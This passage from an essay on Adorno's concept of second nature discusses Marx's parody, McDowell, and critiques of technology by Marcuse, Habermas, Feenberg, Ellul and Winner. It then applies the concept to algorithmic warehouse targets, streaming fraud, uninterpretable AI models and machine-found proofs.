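Breitenstein thinks that Adorno overlooked a way of breaking the spell that Marx had already found. She starts from a July 1969 note in which Adorno wrote that he had long been suspicious of Marx's "language mannerisms". Breitenstein sees these mannerisms as Marx's method of breaking the spell. Marx gives capital a werewolf's hunger for surplus labour, makes commodities into actors and turns their owners into extras in their own lives. She compares this with the theatre of Bertolt Brecht, who made familiar behaviour look strange so that audiences would question it. Readers of *Capital* are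 supposed to recognise their own daily conduct in the parody and feel they must decide whether to continue it.

Adorno was more aware of Marx's parody than the note suggests. In *Lecture, 7 February 1963* (2026), he reads out Marx's remark that Milton was an unproductive worker, because he wrote *Paradise Lost* as a silkworm produces silk and then sold it for £5, while a Leipzig hack who turns out compendia of political economy for a publisher is a productive one. Adorno enjoys the mockery and explains that Marx adopts the rules by which capitalist society calls labour productive and follows them until they become absurd.

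But he uses the passage to show what kind of theory Marx had and doesn't discuss its effect on readers, so Breitenstein's narrower point survives. Her hopes for the parody are harder to defend, since she grants that seeing through the absurdity does not remove it. The shirt manufacturer could laugh at himself while reading *Capital* and still pay £12 the next morning. She also grants that changed property relations would be necessary but not sufficient to remove the absurdity.

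### Is second nature always bad?

Adorno mostly treats second nature as a burden, whereas the contemporary philosopher John McDowell treats it as an achievement. Human beings are born with the capacity to respond to reasons, but they develop it only through upbringing, which McDowell calls *Bildung*. A child learns to see that a promise is a reason to do something, and in time she sees this without effort. McDowell uses this account to dissolve the old opposition between reason and nature. In his view, reason belongs to human nature, although the laws of natural science do not describe it.

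In *Zweite Natur*, Hogh compares McDowell and Adorno by distinguishing subjective second nature, the habits and abilities a person acquires, from objective second nature, the institutions in which she acquires them. McDowell is concerned with the abilities and Adorno mainly with the institutions. On Adorno's behalf, Hogh objects that McDowell's reconciliation of reason and nature would survive even if society became a reign of terror, since children would still learn to give reasons. McDowell could reply that Adorno holds on to an opposition between reason and nature that philosophy can do without. Hogh thinks this reply only partly succeeds, because Adorno believes the opposition expresses a social conflict, which better philosophy would not resolve.

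Adorno cannot, however, object to second nature as such. As Hogh points out, he says that language becomes second nature to those who grow up in it, and that finding one's way into language is a condition of freedom. He also needs the ability McDowell describes, because machinists must be able to ask whether their wage is justified before they can act together to change it. But he can reply to McDowell that the upbringing that gives them this ability may also teach them that £12 is simply what sewing is worth. In *Two sorts of natural history*, Hogh (2022) draws a similar contrast between Adorno, who looks for the social and historical origin of certain norms, and Michael Thompson, who treats them as natural to the human form of life.

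### Does it help to show that natural limits are man-made?

The last criticism is the warning in *The Nature of Critique* that attacks on natural limits can help an economy that demands endless flexibility. An employer may well use the argument that the working day is a convention to justify asking people to be available at night. The article traces the habit of attacking such limits to the Enlightenment. Drawing on Adorno, it proposes that critics instead use these limits to press for change, as environmental justice campaigners do.

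Adorno's texts support this more than his reputation as a critic of everything "natural" suggests. In *Negative Dialectics* he calls self-preservation a true law of nature for all living creatures. In the 1963 lecture he argues that Marx had good reason to leave the concept of nature undeveloped, because it stood for the part of production that human labour does not create. Marx had criticised German socialists for calling labour the source of all wealth and forgetting the material that people work on.

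It is hard to tell a real limit from a false one, since employers have also appealed to nature to keep wages down. A rough test, based on the shirt factory, is to ask what would have to change for the limit to disappear. A different wage law would be enough to make paying £15 possible. A society can change when its members sleep and, to some extent, how long, but no law or form of ownership will let a machinist do without sleep.

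## Does the concept explain technological systems that seem beyond human control?

The 1932 lecture is not about technology, and Adorno took its examples from myth, Baroque drama, the French Revolution and certain houses. To apply the concept of second nature to technology, we have to rely on his later writings, where he asks why people treat machines as if they had a power of their own.

### Adorno's later steps

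In the 1940s, film and radio companies explained the sameness of their products in technical terms. Millions of people wanted entertainment and only a few centres could produce it, so the companies had to standardise their goods and plan them centrally. Adorno and Horkheimer (1944), in *The Culture Industry*, reply that this explanation leaves out that technology has power over society because of the people whose economic hold over society is greatest. They blame standardisation on the job technology does in the present economy, and deny that technology has to develop this way by some law of its own. They compare the telephone, which lets every subscriber speak, with radio, which turned everyone into a listener. Nobody had devised a way for listeners to answer back, and private broadcasters had no freedom. Yet amateurs knew that a radio set can transmit as well as receive, so physics did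 not require radio to be one-way.

*Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Horkheimer and Adorno, 1947), the book that contains this chapter, also has a darker argument. In the preface, Horkheimer and Adorno say that rising productivity gives an advantage to "the technical apparatus and the social groups controlling it", which puts most of the blame on the groups. But in the main essay they trace domination to the wish to master nature, which they find as early as the *Odyssey*. If they are right, taking radio away from the companies would not be enough to end domination.

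In the radio talk *Education After Auschwitz*, Adorno (1966) came closer to the idea of second nature. In a passage quoted in CounterPunch's *Adorno Is Not a Cheery Guy* (2019), he says that people take technology to be "a force of its own" and forget that it extends human dexterity. His example is someone who cleverly designs a railway system to bring victims to Auschwitz quickly and smoothly, and forgets what happens to them there. Adorno was looking for a psychological explanation, and he admitted that he did not know exactly how a particular person comes to overvalue technology in this way.

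Two years later, Adorno (1968) gave a social explanation in "Late Capitalism or Industrial Society?", his address as outgoing chair of the German Society for Sociology. Many sociologists thought that technology now shaped society so thoroughly that Marx's analysis of class was out of date. Adorno answered that society was industrial in its forces of production (roughly, its technology and labour) but still capitalist in its relations of production (the arrangements of ownership and control). He warned against blaming machines, comparing such blame to machine-breaking: "Technics is not the disaster, but rather its intertwining with the social relations". He argued that the pursuit of profit and power had steered invention towards supervision and weapons, while technologies that might have avoided centralisation and violence against nature remained undeveloped.

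The address uses the phrase "second nature" once, probably to describe the relations of production rather than technology. Adorno says that these relations now mediate the productive forces so completely that the relations appear to be the essence of the forces, and that "they have completely become a second nature". In Dennis Redmond's English translation, "they" could refer to either the relations or the forces. It more likely refers to the relations, because Adorno has just denied that technology is to blame for the disaster, and in the next sentence he holds the same "they" responsible for people living in misery when there could be enough for everyone. On this reading, ownership and control are second nature, and technology hides them. Near the end he calls this a "technological veil". People see a technical system and look in vain for anyone who benefits from it.

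This account is promising but hard to test, because Adorno also says that the forces and relations of production each contain the other. We therefore cannot simply remove the social part of a machine and see what remains. Adorno finds similar fetters in the Soviet Union, which had abolished the market, and attributes them to the pressure to industrialise quickly, so private profit cannot be the whole cause.

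### Marcuse, Habermas and Feenberg

Herbert Marcuse, a long-standing colleague of Adorno and Horkheimer, thought that interests in domination enter into the construction of technology and are not just added when somebody misuses it. An assembly line whose speed the foreman sets, for example, is already a means of controlling workers. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that people accept their lack of freedom because it looks like submission to an apparatus that makes life more comfortable, so refusing it seems irrational, like refusing a higher standard of living. In *An Essay on Liberation* (1969), Marcuse used the phrase "second nature" for human needs. The consumer economy, he said, had given people a second nature that tied them to commodities. He thought they could regain control only by developing different needs, and with them a different science and technology.

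Jürgen Habermas, Adorno's former assistant, doubted that there could be a different technology. In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), an essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday, he argued that tools take over the functions of the human body, and that people will need such tools as long as they have to work to survive. He separated work, where people look for effective means to an end, from interaction, where they agree on norms by talking to one another. For Habermas, the development of society as a whole looks natural because it seems to follow from the requirements of technical progress. He attributed this appearance to governments managing the economy with the help of science and treating political questions as technical problems that voters need not discuss. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident, for instance, but they cannot decide as engineers whether a town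 should live with that risk. Habermas's remedy was public discussion, free from domination, about which goals technology should serve.

Andrew Feenberg, who studied with Marcuse, built a theory of technology on Lukács's concept of reification. He agrees with Marcuse that designs contain social choices, but he looks for them in particular devices. One of his examples is the boilers on American steamboats, which exploded for decades and killed thousands of people before Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852. Owners had resisted the cost. Once the rules were in force, thicker walls and safety valves became part of what engineers meant by a boiler, and people forgot the dispute. Feenberg argues that people mistake a design for the only efficient one because the disputes that produced it are over and the winning side's preferences have become technical standards. He thinks that restoring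 control requires workers, users and others whom a technology affects to take part in its design. Users did this with Minitel, a network of home terminals that the French state telephone company distributed mainly for looking up information. They turned it into a means of talking to one another.

Feenberg's version is the easiest to check, because a critic who says that a design conceals a choice should be able to identify the alternative. It is also limited, because the fact that a safer boiler was possible in 1852 does not show that a better design exists for every machine people would like to control.

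### Is the appearance true?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that technology really is autonomous, and that people who feel it is beyond their control are not under an illusion. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" for any method that people have rationally developed for efficiency, whether in engineering, administration or propaganda. He argued that once calculation shows one method is best, nobody really chooses it. For example, when surgeons become able to perform an operation that used to be impossible, performing it is no longer a matter of choice. He did not expect socialism to change this, because a socialist state needs efficient methods as much as a capitalist one.

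This argument is weak because a method is "best" only by some measure. The fastest way to run a warehouse may not be the one with the fewest injuries, and somebody has to decide which matters more. Ellul could reply that competition decides, since a firm or an army that chooses the slower method loses. This is often true, but then the pressure comes from competition, which depends on social arrangements, rather than from technique itself.

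Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines the idea that technology has escaped control. Winner traced the loss of control to several ordinary processes, not to any will in the machines. Inventions have effects that nobody intended, large systems need many other systems to keep running, and organisations change their goals to suit their equipment, which he called "reverse adaptation". A company with an expensive factory, for example, may advertise to create demand for whatever the factory can produce. Winner suggested that people disconnect or dismantle some systems as an experiment, to find out what they had come to depend on. His account is less dramatic than Ellul's and more useful here, because none of these processes requires anyone to forget that people built the system.

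### A target in a warehouse

The concept can explain electronic monitoring at work. Reeves and Sinnicks (2023), in *Totally Administered Heteronomy*, apply Adorno's social criticism to employers who use algorithms to watch and direct their staff. Managers have long wanted this control, and Frederick Taylor set out the classic programme for it in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), but the human supervisors who carried it out could use their judgement and make exceptions. An algorithm can work without this discretion, and the people it affects often don't know what it measures. Reeves and Sinnicks therefore describe such systems as "seemingly 'natural' constraints", a phrase they take from Habermas and not from the 1932 lecture.

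Suppose three people collect goods in a warehouse, at 90, 100 and 110 items an hour. The company's software sets each week's target at the previous week's average and sends a warning to anyone below it. The first target is 100, so the slowest worker speeds up to 100. This raises the average to about 103, which puts two of the three below the next week's target. They speed up as well, and the average rises again. If a worker complains, her supervisor can truthfully say that nobody chose the number.

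However, a manager decided that the target should follow the average, that the software should count items and not injuries, and that a low score should lead to a warning. The workers then put pressure on each other, because each one who speeds up to avoid a warning raises the target for the rest. As with the £12 wage, workers who understand the rule are still bound by it, so this is second nature in a fairly exact sense.

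The case also shows where control could be restored. The company could fix the target at 100 tomorrow without new technology. If it fears being undercut by competitors, a union agreement or a law could set the same limit for the whole trade, as a minimum wage does for pay. Workers might first need a right to see the rule, because they cannot bargain over a calculation they do not know about. Reeves and Sinnicks suggest that this vagueness is harmful, since people who only half understand how an employer is watching them tend to expect the worst. They think this plausibly helps explain why workers in such jobs often do not organise.

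They go too far in saying that managerial algorithms cannot be reasoned with. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can now take into account a worker's explanation that a shelf had collapsed. Whether her explanation changes anything depends on whether the employer lets the system cancel a warning. This correction helps their case more than it hurts it, because it means the coldness they complain of comes from the employer's choice and not from the nature of software.

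They also describe a kind of monitoring that needs hardly any software. In the 1940s Adorno wrote of people who tried to please an executive "they imagine omnipresent" and came to treat every acquaintance as a useful connection. Recruiters now look at applicants' social media, so people act professionally even among friends. Each applicant does this because the others do, though no particular employer has demanded it, and the expectation becomes harder to defy.

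### Algorithms and artificial intelligence

It is hard to find work from 2025 and 2026 that applies the term "second nature" to algorithms or artificial intelligence. Writers who draw on Adorno and his circle more often use the terms reification, fetishism or instrumental reason. Schubert (2026), in *Kritische Theorie und künstliche Intelligenz* ("Critical Theory and Artificial Intelligence"), finds critical theorists "erstaunlich still" (astonishingly quiet) about the subject.

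The nearest equivalent to second nature is "computational ideology", Berry's (2025) term in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* for the tendency to see computation as an independent force and not as infrastructure that people have built. He gives a good example from music streaming, where some entrepreneurs use software to produce endless background music and networks of fake listeners to play it, then collect the payments. By one estimate, such artificial listening made up as much as a tenth of all streams in 2021. People set up the scheme, and it pays only because of how streaming companies divide their revenue, though the music seems to circulate by itself. Berry is less careful when he writes that algorithmic systems reconstruct consciousness itself. He rejects technological determinism, but here he comes close to giving computation the independent power he warns against.

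Berry's *The heteronomy of algorithms*, an older essay that appeared online in 2025 but takes its examples from about 2013, describes how this appearance can develop. People build new systems on top of existing ones until the old ones are too costly to replace, and a platform that began as one option among several becomes "naturalized". Berry adds that a website may hide large numbers of people doing work that users attribute to a machine. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) defines AI as any relationship in which people hand over some of their mental work to machines or algorithms, and makes this hidden labour part of the definition. It also uses Adorno's 1968 phrase "technological veil". The definition is so broad that it would include a pocket calculator, which hides little of concern.

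Hayner (2025), in *Maschinendämmerung* ("Twilight of the Machines"), suggests that because AI relies entirely on existing data, it could be seen as a cynical fulfilment of Lukács's theory of reification. This is close to the 1932 lecture's theme of past history hardening into something like nature. For example, if a company trains a program on its old hiring decisions, the program may reproduce the managers' prejudices in scores that look neutral. But some current systems don't fit this description because they also learn by trial and error on new problems.

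Schubert directs the suspicion at the critics themselves. He compares AI with the mechanical reproduction of art, which in Benjamin's view showed that the "aura" of an original work was a historical product rather than a property of the work. AI may show the same about the supposed uniqueness of human intelligence. He also thinks Horkheimer's attack on instrumental reason was one-sided, because it largely ignored what science and technology had done for knowledge, freedom and medicine. This is a useful warning to anyone who applies the concept to technology, because the concept can expose ideas about human beings as well as ideas about machines.

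### When the obstacle is technical

The difficulty with all these accounts is that a system may be beyond human control because nobody knows how to control it, not because anyone has forgotten who made it. *The Man, The Artist, The Machine* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, holds that we find AI alien "precisely because we fail to recognize ourselves in what we have made". But the engineers who train a large neural network know that they made it. They can inspect all the billions of numbers inside it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer, because the training process set those numbers and no person wrote them as rules.

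This refutes Adorno's 1966 explanation, that people overvalue technology because they forget where it comes from, but it is a weaker objection to his 1968 one. Technical difficulty can explain why engineers cannot predict a system, but not why a company sells it anyway or why its rivals feel they must do the same. To explain that, we have to look at who owns the system, who profits and who bears the risk.

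Both kinds of cause can be present in one case. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. About ten thousand AI agents had found it in 88 hours, and it came with 616,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, wrote soon afterwards that, as far as anyone had said publicly, no human had read the proof in full. He expects later proofs to be unreadable, because developers reward their systems for producing proofs that the checker accepts, but not for making them clear.

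Developers choose what to reward, and they could try to reward clarity as well. If that made their systems slower to find proofs, each company might hesitate for fear of falling behind, even if all of them would prefer proofs that people could understand. That part of the problem is second nature. But logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s that any sufficiently strong formal system has some short theorems whose only proofs in that system are enormously long. Changing the law or who owns the companies would not make those proofs short enough to read there.

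For technological systems, we have to ask what would have to change, as we did for the £15 wage, and also whether people already know how to make that change. In the warehouse they do, so the concept fits. It also fits the streaming scheme, since the companies could change how they pay, although catching fake listeners is partly a technical task. It does not fit nuclear waste, which will remain dangerous for thousands of years under any form of society, though it may help explain why governments kept producing the waste before they had anywhere to put it.

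Many systems fall in between. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a model that nobody can interpret. The model is hard to interpret for technical reasons, but the bank could go back to a list of ten published rules, though it might then make more bad loans. After some years this becomes harder, because the experienced loan officers have left and other departments have built software around the model's scores. The bank would then have to keep using the model while it hired and trained new staff.
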